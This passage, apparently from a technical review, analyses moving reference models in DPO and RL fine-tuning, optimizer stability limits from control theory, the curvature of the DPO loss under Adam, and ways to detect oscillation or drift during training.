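Reinforcement learning research gives reasons both for and against moving the reference. *FABSVer* (2026) derives an upper limit on the reward that depends on the policy's KL divergence from the reference. With a fixed reference, the reward can hardly improve once that divergence stops growing. Replacing the reference with the current policy resets the divergence to zero. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in eight successive runs. When progress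 stalled or scores fell sharply, they replaced the reference with a recent policy and reset the optimizer's state, after which training recovered. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one helped. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that a moving reference lets an image generator drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates, and adds a KL penalty towards the original model.

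### Soft and hard updates in TR-DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, brought moving references into offline preference training. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), updates the reference in one of two ways. The soft update runs after every step and sets the reference's parameters to μ times their old value plus 1 − μ times the policy's. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every T steps. TR-IPO applies the same updates to IPO.

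Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that as margins grow, DPO's curvature factor shrinks and the loss surface flattens. They suggest that if preferred responses have started to lose probability by then, training can do little to reverse the decline. Copying the policy into the reference returns every margin to zero, which restores the gradient and curvature factors to their starting values.

To a control engineer, moving the reference is an unusual way to stabilise a system because it returns the optimizer's loop gain to its highest value. On a single pair, it changes only the speed of gradient flow and not its path, as changing β does. Gorbatovski and colleagues' toy experiment used only one pair and a tiny recurrent network that could produce nine sequences. DPO shifted probability to sequences outside the pair, while both TR-DPO versions shifted it to the preferred sequence. Under gradient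 flow, the TR-DPO runs could only have moved further along the same path as DPO. With many pairs, the path can change because a reset restores full weight to pairs the model has already learned.

In the main experiments, two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models were trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in per cent, length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | TR-DPO, μ = 0.2 | TR-DPO, T = 32 | IPO | TR-IPO, μ = 0.2 | TR-IPO, T = 32 |
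|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 15.9 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6 | 34.7 | 32.4 | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |

The gains on the base model are large, but the DPO and IPO scores come from the SimPO study, not new runs. The chosen μ and T also gave the base model its best AlpacaEval 2 results of all the values tried. The gains on Arena-Hard are smaller.

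In the sweep behind these choices, TR-DPO's win rate on the base model rose from 17.2 per cent at μ = 0.9 to 27.3 per cent at μ = 0.2, and from 20.3 per cent at T = 256 to 27.7 per cent at T = 32. Training became unstable at μ = 0.1 and at values of T below 16, so the best settings lie close to the unstable ones.

An earlier result on summarisation is harder to interpret. With a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and T = 512, TR-DPO beat DPO in 49.4 per cent of comparisons and lost in 41.0 per cent. One epoch on that dataset takes about 573 steps at the listed batch size of 128, so the reference would have changed only once, with about 60 steps left and the learning rate at about an eighth of its peak. A change that late is unlikely to have caused an eight-point lead, and at 12 billion parameters TR-DPO with the same setting lost slightly more often than it won.

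For the same β, TR-DPO ends further from the starting model than DPO does, so Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared policies at equal KL divergence from that model. At large divergences, GPT-4 rated the TR-DPO policies' answers to 150 provocative prompts higher than the DPO policies' answers. In a matched pair of runs, TR-DPO also gave both preferred and rejected responses higher log-probabilities than DPO did, which means less likelihood displacement. These results are the best evidence that a moving reference does more than let the policy move further from the starting model, though they come from one small model and one judge.

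### The gap between policy and reference

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) analyses the stability of an averaged reference in reinforcement learning. Its method, EMA-PG, maximises a reward minus β times the KL divergence from a running average of the policy.

The analysis uses the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive a policy's output distribution is to its parameters:

F = E[∇log π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x)ᵀ],

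with the average taken over prompts and the policy's own responses. If δ is a small difference between the parameters of policy and reference, their KL divergence is about ½δᵀFδ. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ, is the direction in which a small parameter change alters the outputs most.

The gradient of this approximate KL divergence is Fδ. With u for the reward gradient, one step changes the policy's parameters θ and the reference's parameters θ_ref as follows:

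θ ← θ + η(u − βFδ),

θ_ref ← μθ_ref + (1 − μ)θ.

The reference update uses the old θ, so on its own it shrinks the gap to μδ. Adding the policy's step gives

δₜ₊₁ = (μI − ηβF)δₜ + ηu.

Along the most sensitive direction, each step multiplies the gap by μ − c, where c = ηβλ. The reward gradient adds a constant push. Three regimes follow, here with examples for μ = 0.99:

| Range of c | Behaviour of the gap | Example | Multiplier |
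|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to μ | Decays smoothly | c = 0.1 | 0.89 |
| μ to 1 + μ | Flips sign at every step and decays | c = 1.5 | −0.51 |
| Above 1 + μ | Flips sign at every step and grows | c = 2.1 | −1.11 |

The result assumes that the gap is small, that u and F change very little over that period, and that the optimizer is plain gradient ascent.

A fixed reference corresponds to μ = 1, for which the limit on c is 2. Averaging makes small gaps decay faster, but it lowers that limit, to 1.99 at μ = 0.99 and to 1.2 at μ = 0.2. The stability condition therefore cannot explain why an averaged reference would stabilise an unstable run.

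### What stability of the gap leaves out

A stable gap is compatible with a policy that never stops moving. Under a constant reward gradient, the gap along a direction with a given c settles at

δ\* = ηu/(1 − μ + c).

The reference then advances by (1 − μ)δ\* per step, and the policy must advance at the same speed to keep the gap constant. Without any reference it would move by ηu per step, so the averaged reference reduces its speed to a fraction

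(1 − μ)/(1 − μ + c).

With μ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, the averaged reference slows the policy's drift to 9 per cent of its unanchored speed. A fixed reference with the same c would stop the drift after a distance equal to ten unanchored steps. The averaged reference slows drift less in less sensitive directions, where c is smaller. At c = 0.001, the policy still drifts at 91 per cent of its unanchored speed.

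The conclusion holds without the linear approximation. A running average of the policy stops moving only when it equals the policy, and the KL penalty then has no gradient. Any equilibrium is therefore one that the reward alone would produce. The coefficient β still affects how fast the policy reaches equilibrium, but it no longer affects where that equilibrium is.

In DPO, a reference equal to the policy makes every margin zero. At zero, a pair still contributes a gradient unless its labels are evenly split, so most of the equilibria described earlier disappear. Unless the gradients from different pairs cancel, noisy labels no longer keep DPO at a finite distance from the starting model, and IPO no longer stops at its target. Wang's ADPO theorem does not resolve this, because its guarantee covers only the periods between reference updates. IPO still gained more than DPO from a moving reference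 on AlpacaEval 2, so losing its equilibrium did not prevent it from improving on that benchmark.

The one-pair DPO equation shows how misleading a logged margin can become. If z is the scaled margin over the current reference, a soft update gives

zₜ₊₁ = μzₜ + ηβ²g²σ(−zₜ),

where g is again the length of the margin's gradient. For μ below 1 this has an equilibrium even when every label agrees. The next table takes β = 0.05 and ηβ²g² = 0.04, with g held constant, and gives margins in nats.

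| Reference | Over current reference, step 5,000 | Over starting model, step 500 | Over starting model, step 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 106 | 58 | 106 |
| Average, μ = 0.99 | 21 | 114 | 1,050 |
| Copied every 32 steps | 0 to 11 | 172 | 1,720 |
| Average, μ = 0.2 | 0.5 | 198 | 1,980 |

The faster the reference moves, the more stable the usual training logs look, but the further the policy drifts. For this pair, the drift slows to logarithmic growth with a fixed reference but stays linear with every moving reference in the table.

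A second, fixed anchor restores a limit. Suppose a KL penalty towards the starting model has its own gain c₀, defined like c. The policy then comes to rest at a distance of ηu/c₀ from the start. In the linear model, the combined system is stable if

c/(1 + μ) + c₀/2 < 1,

so the two penalties draw on the same stability margin. The diffusion method described above uses this combination. Chen and colleagues' partly refreshed reference, which keeps a share of the original model, has a similar effect between rounds.

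### Results with averaged references

Zhang and Ba compared EMA-PG with fixed-reference GRPO on mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 50.8 to 53.9 per cent, with gains on all six test sets. On questions that require a search engine, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA rose from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent.

The averaged reference accounts for less than a third of the HotpotQA gain, raising accuracy to 34.5 per cent on its own. The rest came in a run that added a new KL estimator and halved the learning rate. The estimator computes the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples the others. WARP, an older method with an averaged reference, scored a mean of 10.6 per cent over seven search datasets, compared with 31.2 for GRPO. Zhang and Ba attribute WARP's low score to its penalty on whole responses instead of single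 tokens.

None of these runs tests the stability condition. Zhang and Ba report no value of c and no run in which the gap oscillated, but they note that the average squared length of ∇log π gives an upper bound on λ. With their learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.001, plain gradient ascent would need a λ of about 10⁹ before the gap began to flip. They used Adam, whose rescaling could make the effective c much larger. They also updated the reference only every tenth step. With μ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, this less frequent updating cuts the drift from 9 to about 1 per cent of the unanchored speed and returns the limit on c to about 2. All the experiments used reinforcement learning, so they are indirect evidence about DPO.

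The reference moves at very different speeds in different methods. Zhang and Ba's method mixes about 0.1 per cent of the policy into the reference per step, and TR-DPO mixes in up to 80 per cent. *RealDPO* (2025), a method for video generation, mixes in 0.4 per cent at each periodic update. A single conclusion about moving references is unlikely to hold for all of these methods.

Self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself, gives conflicting results even when the copy is updated at similar speeds. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher was stable but weaker, using the current model as the teacher made training diverge, and a running average of the model worked best. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), an average that absorbed 5 per cent of the model per update did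 worse than a frozen teacher. Responses shortened sharply, which the paper attributes to confident outputs producing an even more confident teacher. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the same 5 per cent rate caused both safety and general ability to collapse. In self-distillation, the moving model supplies the training target, so nothing outside the loop corrects its errors, whereas in RLHF and DPO the reward or the labels come from elsewhere.

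An old reference can also harm training. *ARMOR* (2026) continued reinforcement learning from the best checkpoint of an earlier run. Penalising distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so it used that checkpoint as the reference instead. A fixed reference pulls the policy back towards itself, which may hurt a policy that has since improved a great deal.

### A measurement for DPO

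TR-DPO's failures at fast update rates can be used to test the lag theory. If oscillation caused them, a run at μ = 0.1 should fail when c exceeds 1.1, and a run at μ = 0.2 only when c exceeds 1.2. One run failed and the other did not, so if c was similar in both, it would have to lie between 1.1 and 1.2. Oscillation explains the failures with hard updates less well. The reference is frozen between copies, and the margin over a frozen reference only rises on a pair with a clean label, so an isolated pair cannot oscillate.

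An experiment could distinguish oscillation of the gap from drift of the policy by repeating the sweep of μ and T and recording two margins for the same held-out pairs at every step, one over the current reference and one over the starting model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains with DPO in successive stages, each with a new reference, but uses the starting model for evaluation. If the gap is oscillating, the first margin will rise and fall on alternate steps, and a smaller learning rate should stop it. If the policy is drifting, the first margin will stay level while the second keeps rising. A smaller learning rate would then only delay the failure, but a weak penalty towards the starting model should prevent it. Comparison with fixed-reference runs that reach the same KL divergence from the starting model would show whether moving the reference improves the answers or only moves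 the policy further from that model.

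## Whether step-size limits hold for the optimizers in use

The stability limits derived so far assume plain gradient steps on a fixed quadratic loss, where training converges if the loop gain ηh is below 2. In practice, developers fine-tune language models on small batches with a non-quadratic loss, using optimizers that accumulate past gradients and rescale them. Some of these differences change the limit, and others change what happens when training exceeds it.

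### The optimizer as a filter

Control theory splits training into two parts that feed each other. The loss turns the current parameters into a gradient, and the optimizer turns the history of gradients into an update. If the update is a fixed weighted sum of past gradients, with weight qⱼ on the gradient from j steps ago, the optimizer is a linear filter. Along a direction of curvature h, the error then follows

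eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − ηh(q₀eₜ + q₁eₜ₋₁ + q₂eₜ₋₂ + …).

Trying a solution of the form eₜ = rᵗ, where r is the multiplier per step, gives

r − 1 + ηh·Q(r) = 0, with Q(r) = q₀ + q₁/r + q₂/r² + ….

The solutions r are the eigenvalues of the loop, which control engineers call its poles. A root locus plots the poles in the complex plane as the gain ηh rises from zero. The stability limit is the gain at which the first pole reaches the unit circle.

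Momentum carries a share m of each step over to the next, so qⱼ = mʲ. At the limit the pole is at r = −1, which means that the error and the gradient flip sign at every step. The remembered gradients then partly cancel the current one:

Q(−1) = 1 − m + m² − … = 1/(1 + m).

Setting r = −1 in the equation gives ηh/(1 + m) = 2, so the largest sharpness the loop tolerates is

h = 2(1 + m)/η.

For m = 0.9, the stability limit on curvature is 3.8/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. Momentum also speeds up movement along gently curved directions tenfold, because a gradient that keeps the same sign accumulates to 1/(1 − m) = 10 times its size.

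The root locus shows that such a loop can become unstable suddenly. For m = 0.81, the two poles start at 1 and 0.81, meet at a gain of 0.01 and travel round a circle of radius 0.9 until the gain is 3.61. Over this range, which is nearly the whole stable range, errors shrink by the same 10 per cent per step. One pole then moves outwards and reaches −1 at a gain of 3.62, where the loop stops being stable.

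*The Road Taken* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proves that any positive mixture of simple running averages, which includes the usual forms of momentum, first becomes unstable at r = −1, where the error changes sign at every step. A filter that averages its input twice in succession can become unstable at a different point on the unit circle. With averaging coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7, the formula for an alternating signal gives a curvature limit of 26.4/η, but the true limit is about 2.57/η, where the error oscillates with a period of roughly eight steps. In the paper's tests on a quadratic with a curvature of 1, the limit fell between learning rates of 2.571 and 2.584.

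The same method covers a minimum that moves, as it can when the reference does. Van Scoy and Bianchin (2025), in *Temporal Variabilities Limit Convergence Rates in Gradient-Based Online Optimization*, study the simplest filters that can track such a minimum exactly. They prove that the guaranteed error factor per step cannot be smaller than

((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))^(1/n),

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature and n the number of modes in the motion. A fixed minimum has n = 1 and one that moves at constant speed has n = 2. For κ = 100, halving the error therefore takes at least 35 steps in the first case and 69 in the second, however slow the motion.

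All these results need a quadratic loss, because only then is the gradient a fixed linear function of the error. Integral quadratic constraints, which Lessard, Recht and Packard applied to optimizers in 2016, remove this requirement by replacing the exact gradient with an inequality that every gradient in some class satisfies. If the curvature always lies between two positive values h₁ and h₂, the gradient v at an error e obeys

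(v − h₁e)·(h₂e − v) ≥ 0.

Equivalently, v lies within a distance ½(h₂ − h₁)‖e‖ of the vector ½(h₁ + h₂)e. One gradient step then multiplies the length of the error by at most the larger of |1 − ηh₁| and |1 − ηh₂|. This factor is below one whenever η < 2/h₂, so plain gradient descent has the same step-size limit on every loss in the class as it does on quadratic losses.

Proving stability for an optimizer with memory requires a computer search for a Lyapunov function that covers both the error and the memory. The search can fail because the optimizer may not converge. Lessard and colleagues found a one-dimensional loss with curvature between 1 and 25 on which momentum cycles forever when it uses the settings that converge fastest on quadratics. DPO falls outside the class of losses whose curvature stays between positive bounds, since the loss on a cleanly labelled pair has no minimum and a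 network's loss can have negative curvature.

### Training that hovers at the limit

Neural network training often doesn't diverge when it reaches the limit. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in full-batch gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness tends to rise to 2/η and then hover there. The loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer stretches. They named this behaviour the edge of stability.

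Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, explains why the curvature heads for that value. Let dₖ be the k-th step and cₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. The loss then changes by exactly

L(θₖ₊₁) − L(θₖ) = −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − cₖ).

Summing over K steps gives

Σ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − cₖ) = 2(L(θ₀) − L(θ_K)).

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so the right-hand side has an upper bound. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit and the loss stays bounded, the weighted average of cₖ must approach 2/η. In a run on an image classifier with η = 0.5, both cₖ and the sharpness levelled off near 2/η = 4.

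This argument need not apply to DPO. When a model can separate all its pairs, the steps shrink along with the loss, and their total squared length can stay finite. A DPO run also starts at a loss of only 0.69, so Litman's lower bound on the largest cₖ is positive only once the sum of η‖∇L‖² over the run exceeds 0.69. That sum is the total reduction in loss predicted from the gradients alone, and the loss cannot fall by more than 0.69.

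Litman's identity does not explain why a run stays near the edge instead of diverging. He cites a proof by Damian and colleagues that third-order terms in the loss provide the stabilizing feedback, because overshooting along the sharpest direction pushes the parameters towards regions of lower curvature. Sharpness then settles at the linear limit, and a run can spend most of its time there while still improving.

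### How well the root locus predicts the limit

Lee and Lee tested the predicted limits on a small image classifier with five hidden layers, using the full CIFAR-10 training set at every step. They tried each of 14 optimizer settings at five learning rates. The table gives the measured sharpness divided by the predicted limit, as the range of medians across learning rates. For Adam, AdamW, RMSProp and AdaGrad, the sharpness and the limit both refer to the rescaled curvature explained below.

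| Optimizer | Predicted limit | Measured sharpness ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 0.90–1.62 |
| Momentum, m = 0.9 | 3.8/η | 0.82–0.96 |
| Nesterov momentum, m = 0.9 | 1.36/η | 0.84–1.12 |
| Adam | 38/η | 0.93–0.98 |
| AdamW | 38/η | 0.96–1.02 |
| RMSProp | 2/η | 1.35–1.65 |
| Double averaging, 0.4 and 0.7 | 2.57/η | 0.98–2.65 |
| AdaGrad | 2/η | 1.42–21.07 |

The agreement is good for Adam and AdamW, the optimizers that matter most here. It looks slightly better than it is, because each median covers only the period from when the ratio first exceeded 0.75 until it last fell below that value. A median far below 1 was therefore almost impossible. The results for RMSProp and AdaGrad rest on very few measurements near the limit.

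Lee and Lee attribute the large ratios to updates that do not point along the sharpest direction, and propose a measure that uses the update actually taken:

1 + ΔL/(η × gradient · update),

where ΔL is the change in loss and the dot product is the rate at which the update should reduce it. The measure is near 0 when the loss falls as fast as the gradient suggests, 1 when curvature cancels the whole gain and above 1 when the loss rises. Its median was 0.98 for gradient descent and about 1.00 for AdaGrad at the highest learning rate. It also took 5 milliseconds to compute instead of 110 for the sharpness. But any run whose loss falls at most steps has a median below 1, so this apparent upper bound is partly a restatement of the fact that training works.

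A second paper, *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (Lee and Lee, 2026), extends the test to minibatches. Lee and Lee trained three kinds of image classifier, including a small vision transformer, with ten optimizers and batches of 4,096. At low learning rates, the final loss and sharpness hardly depended on the optimizer once they multiplied the learning rate η by Q(1), the optimizer's response to a constant gradient. At high learning rates, the sharpness followed the limit from the root locus. They show this agreement in plots but don't report a numerical error.

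Neither paper tested a language model or a preference loss, and the second excluded optimizers that rescale gradients. Applying their results to DPO requires knowing the curvature of its loss.

### The curvature of the DPO loss

Differentiating −log σ(βΔ) twice with respect to the parameters gives the Hessian for one pair:

H = β²σ(z)σ(−z) ∇Δ∇Δᵀ − βσ(−z) ∇²Δ.

The first term has a single nonzero eigenvalue, β²σ(z)σ(−z)g², where g is the length of the margin's gradient. The second term comes from the margin's curvature and can have either sign. If g stays constant, the first term shrinks as the pair is learned, because σ(z)σ(−z) falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.105 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5. The weight on the second term also falls. Under plain gradient descent, unlimited margin growth therefore lowers a pair's loop gain, whereas step-size instability involves a rise in gain.

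A growing gradient can reverse this. In the DPO run in the LSC-DPO paper, the margin's gradient grew nearly fourfold while σ(z)σ(−z) fell by only 5 per cent. If the batch is treated as one pair, the first curvature term rose about fourteenfold.

With many pairs, the sharpness also depends on how much their gradients overlap. If all the gradients are equal, the average loss is as sharp as the loss on a single pair. If they are orthogonal, each pair's curvature is divided by the number of pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) measured the overlap in a preference-trained Mistral-7B model in *Learning Where It Matters*. The median cosine between a pair's margin gradient and the average over its batch of about 64 pairs was 0.084. Orthogonal gradients of equal length would give 1/√64 = 0.125, because the batch average includes the pair's own gradient. Most pairs therefore share little curvature, at least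 at that checkpoint.

They also measured sharpness while testing GAPO, which gives less weight to pairs whose margin falls sharply when the parameters change slightly. To save computation, they considered only the output layer, which turns hidden states into token scores, and averaged the eigenvalues over training batches.

| Method | Largest eigenvalue | Most negative eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 149.6 | −143.1 |
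| SimPO | 158.8 | −106.9 |
| GAPO | 145.1 | −81.4 |

The learning rates in the paper range from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, which puts 2/η between 2 and 4 million. The measured sharpness is about 13,000 to 27,000 times smaller. Leaving out the other layers can only lower the largest eigenvalue, but the measurement also averages the eigenvalues of separate batches, which can overstate the eigenvalue of the average loss and never understates it. Cho and colleagues do not say which model they measured or at what stage of training. Still, including the rest of the network would have to raise the sharpness more than ten-thousandfold before plain gradient descent became unstable at these learning rates.

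The negative eigenvalues are more surprising. They must come from the second term in H, because the first is never negative. In the output layer, with the hidden states fixed, the log-probability of any response is a concave function of the weights. Raising the log-probability of the preferred response therefore adds positive curvature to the loss, and lowering that of the rejected response adds negative curvature. For DPO, the most negative eigenvalue is almost as large in magnitude as the largest positive one, so an analysis that keeps only the first term would miss much of the curvature.

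Along a direction of curvature −143, each gradient step multiplies a deviation by 1 + 143η. An epoch on 60,000 pairs with batches of 128 takes about 470 steps, so at η = 10⁻⁶ the deviation would grow by about 7 per cent over the epoch. The negative curvature is therefore harmless over one epoch of plain gradient descent, but few developers use it at these learning rates.

### Why Adam needs a rescaled curvature

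Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of its recent size, Dᵢ. The effective learning rate for that parameter is η/Dᵢ, and small gradients can make it thousands of times larger than η. The relevant curvature is therefore the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H, where D is the diagonal matrix of the values Dᵢ. Adam's average also gives each new gradient a weight of 1 − m. With the usual m = 0.9, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is

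2(1 + m)/[(1 − m)η] = 38/η.

*Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy* (Hussain and Fang, 2025) summarises work by Cohen and colleagues (2022) on how Adam behaves at this limit. The preconditioned sharpness stays near the limit while the ordinary sharpness can keep rising. At small learning rates, crossing the limit causes oscillations with large gradients, which increase D and so lower the preconditioned sharpness again. Plain gradient descent lacks this stabilising loop.

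For DPO, the rescaling undoes the reassuring result about margin growth. Take one pair whose gradient changes slowly. Ignoring the small constant in Adam's denominator, Dᵢ is approximately βσ(−z)|∂Δ/∂θᵢ|. The first curvature term then has the preconditioned eigenvalue

βσ(z) · Σᵢ|∂Δ/∂θᵢ|.

The shrinking factor σ(−z) has cancelled. As the margin grows, the remaining factor rises from β/2 to β, whereas under plain gradient descent the corresponding factor falls to zero. In practice the cancellation is only partial, because D lags behind the gradient. By default, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, roughly twice the length of the one-epoch run above.

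This formula also allows a rough estimate of the loop gain. At z = 0, the formula gives the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which for 8 billion parameters is at most about 89,000 times the gradient norm. In the DPO run mentioned above, the gradient norm was about 30 before the control threshold and about 90 after it. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the loop gain would be at most 2.7 before the threshold and, allowing for the change in z, about 13 after it. The limit is 38, so the stability margin calculated from these upper bounds falls from 14 to 3.

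These figures are crude because they treat the batch as one pair and omit the second-order term, which could make the true gain larger. The calculation also leaves out minibatch noise in D and uses one size for all gradient entries, which biases the estimate upward. Even so, the figures show that the ten-thousandfold gap between the output-layer sharpness and 2/η is no evidence that a run with Adam is safe.

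Adam's small learning rates in preference training do not settle whether runs reach the step-size limit. For a given gradient norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries can grow with the square root of the number of parameters. If it does, a rate of 10⁻⁶ for a model with 8 billion parameters is comparable to 10⁻⁴ for Lee and Lee's classifier, which has 777,000. Their Adam runs hovered near the limit at rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. However, those runs had many passes through the data in which to approach the limit, while most DPO runs have one.

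### Batches, clipping, LoRA and warm-up

Hussain and Fang describe a finding by Andreyev and Beneventano that in minibatch training, the sharpness of the full loss levels off below 2/η. Batch sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, does reach 2/η. Noise can make the loss wobble at any curvature, but repeated overshooting begins only when batch sharpness reaches that limit. Full-loss sharpness below 2/η therefore does not prove that training is stable.

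This effect is probably weaker in one-epoch DPO than in image classification. A direction that matters only to one pair has 469 times as much curvature in a batch of 128 as in the average over 60,000 pairs. But that pair does not appear in the next batch, so the error cannot oscillate along that direction. Repeated overshooting can occur only along directions that many pairs share. The batches of 4,096 in Lee and Lee's second paper were large enough to avoid most of these complications, so its results are harder to apply to preference training.

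Gradient clipping doesn't change the step-size limit, but it changes what happens when the step size exceeds it. Suppose we run plain gradient descent on a quadratic and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C. Small errors still grow when ηh exceeds 2. But once the gradient reaches length C, every step has length ηC, so the error oscillates between two points that distance apart instead of diverging.

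The effect of clipping is less clear with Adam. If the gradient norm is 30 to 90 and the threshold is 1, a common default, clipping shortens the gradient at every step, and Adam then largely cancels the change in scale. Clipping still prevents one unusual batch from dominating, but it also keeps large gradients from increasing the preconditioner D, which may weaken the feedback loop that brings preconditioned sharpness back down.

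The available experiment cannot separate these effects. Hussain and Fang trained a small network on 5,000 images, clipping each example's gradient at a norm of 3 and adding noise, as differential privacy requires. Under gradient descent, strong noise kept the sharpness below the usual limit, but at the largest learning rates the sharpness often exceeded it. In most of the Adam runs, the sharpness stayed below the limit. They tried only one clipping threshold, always with noise. Andreyev and Beneventano had found that adding noise to gradient descent is not enough to reproduce minibatch behaviour.

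Large gradients alone are also a poor sign of instability. Cho and colleagues trained SimPO on different 30 per cent subsets of the data. Half of all steps had gradient norms above 100 when they used the pairs whose margins were most sensitive to parameter changes, and none did when they used the least sensitive pairs. The run on the most sensitive pairs drifted further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of 0.197 against 0.056, but it reduced the training loss more and its validation accuracy was almost the same (61.8 against 62.1 per cent).

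With LoRA, curvature has to be measured with respect to the small matrices being trained, because the curvature of the full model can differ. LoRA adds the product of two such matrices to the original weights, so scaling up one matrix increases the curvature with respect to the other. The product also adds a second-order term even where the model is linear in its original weights.

LoRA does not obviously make Adam safer, because developers usually raise the learning rate when they use it. Training 40 million added parameters instead of 8 billion lowers the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries by a factor of 14, if the gradient norm stays the same. But Xu and colleagues, for example, used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with LoRA, at least 20 times the rates in Cho and colleagues' paper, so the two changes roughly cancel.

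Warm-up mainly affects when the step-size limit is most likely to matter. Cho and colleagues raise the learning rate over the first 10 per cent of training and then lower it along a cosine curve. The warm-up keeps Adam's first steps small while its estimate of D rests on only a few batches. With constant curvature, the loop gain peaks at the end of warm-up. Three quarters of the way through the decay, the learning rate is at 15 per cent of its peak, so the limit on preconditioned sharpness is nearly seven times higher than at the end of warm-up. A step-size instability that late would need a large rise in preconditioned sharpness. The fourteenfold rise in ordinary curvature estimated above makes such a rise conceivable, although Adam's D would absorb part of it.

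Of these four practices, minibatching and LoRA weaken predictions based on published sharpness values the most, because they change what has to be measured. Clipping makes an unstable loop weaker evidence that a run will fail. Warm-up only requires updating the limit as the learning rate changes.

### Following one run to failure

We lack measurements of the preconditioned sharpness throughout a DPO run that fails. One could take a standard run with AdamW and clean labels, then repeat it with the same β and data order, doubling the peak learning rate each time until training breaks down. The last run that works and the first that fails would form a matched pair.

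Every 20 steps, both runs would record the largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H, using the optimizer's D and the parameters it trains. Dividing this eigenvalue by the limit, 38/η at the current learning rate, shows how close the run is to the limit. The eigenvalue should be measured on a fixed set of pairs as well as the current batch, because the two can give different results. The two terms of the DPO Hessian should also be measured separately, to show whether any increase comes from growing margin gradients or from the curvature of the margin itself. An estimate from eight Hessian-vector products takes about as much compute as 16 gradient computations, so measuring one batch would add roughly 80 per cent to a run's compute, and measuring the fixed set would add at least another 80 per cent.

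If the step size causes the failure, the ratio should reach about 1 before the loss jumps, and successive updates along the sharpest direction should begin to alternate in sign. Restarting with half the learning rate from a checkpoint just before the jump should prevent it. A run that fails while the ratio is at 0.01 has some other problem, such as likelihood displacement or a numerical error. If the ratio stays near 1 for hundreds of steps without harm, then DPO can train at the edge of stability too, and crossing the limit would not predict failure.

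## Whether oscillation and collapse can be detected in time

A pattern can serve as a warning only if it appears early and looks different from ordinary noise. A measurement that changes only when a run fails can help explain the failure, but it comes too late to prevent it.

### Four patterns to look for

The analyses in earlier sections imply a different pattern for each kind of failure:

| Cause | What to log | Pattern | How often to log |
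|---|---|---|---|
| Step size too large | Update along the sharpest direction | Flips sign at every step | Every step |
| Rotating preferences | Share of each kind of answer | Regular cycle over several rounds | Every round |
| Lagging reference | Margin over the current reference | Overshoots, then settles in shrinking swings | Every few steps |
| No equilibrium | Margin over the starting model | Keeps rising | At steps 50, 100, 200, 400 and so on |

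The sign flip is easy to miss in standard logs. On a quadratic, the loss is the same at equal distances on either side of the minimum, so it grows without alternating even though the parameters switch sides at every step. Logging every tenth step records the parameters on the same side each time, and averaging them over ten steps nearly cancels the flip.

Shrinking swings are weak evidence of a lagging reference. With plain gradient steps, the lag equation for an averaged reference allows only smooth decay or a sign flip at every step. Adding momentum of 0.9, with μ = 0.99 and c = 0.1, produces swings that repeat about every 19 steps and shrink by two-thirds each cycle. But a fixed reference with the same momentum produces almost the same swings, so momentum is the more likely cause.

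Recording the margin at intervals that double each time helps to show whether a rising margin will level off. A margin that grows logarithmically rises by the same amount in each interval, one that grows linearly rises by twice as much as in the previous interval, and one that is approaching an equilibrium eventually rises by less and less.

### Telling a cycle from noise

Autocorrelation measures how well a series matches a copy of itself shifted by k places:

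ρₖ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)².

For n independent random values, ρₖ usually stays within 2/√n of zero. Suppose two teams each train for 12 rounds and record how far the share of one kind of answer is from its average, in percentage points:

- Team A: 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1
- Team B: −1, 2, 1, 1, −1, −2, 2, −1, −1, 1, −2, 1

Team A's numbers follow a six-round cycle, like the one calculated earlier for rotating preferences. Team B has the same numbers in a scrambled order.

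| Shift k | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | −0.33 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.17 |

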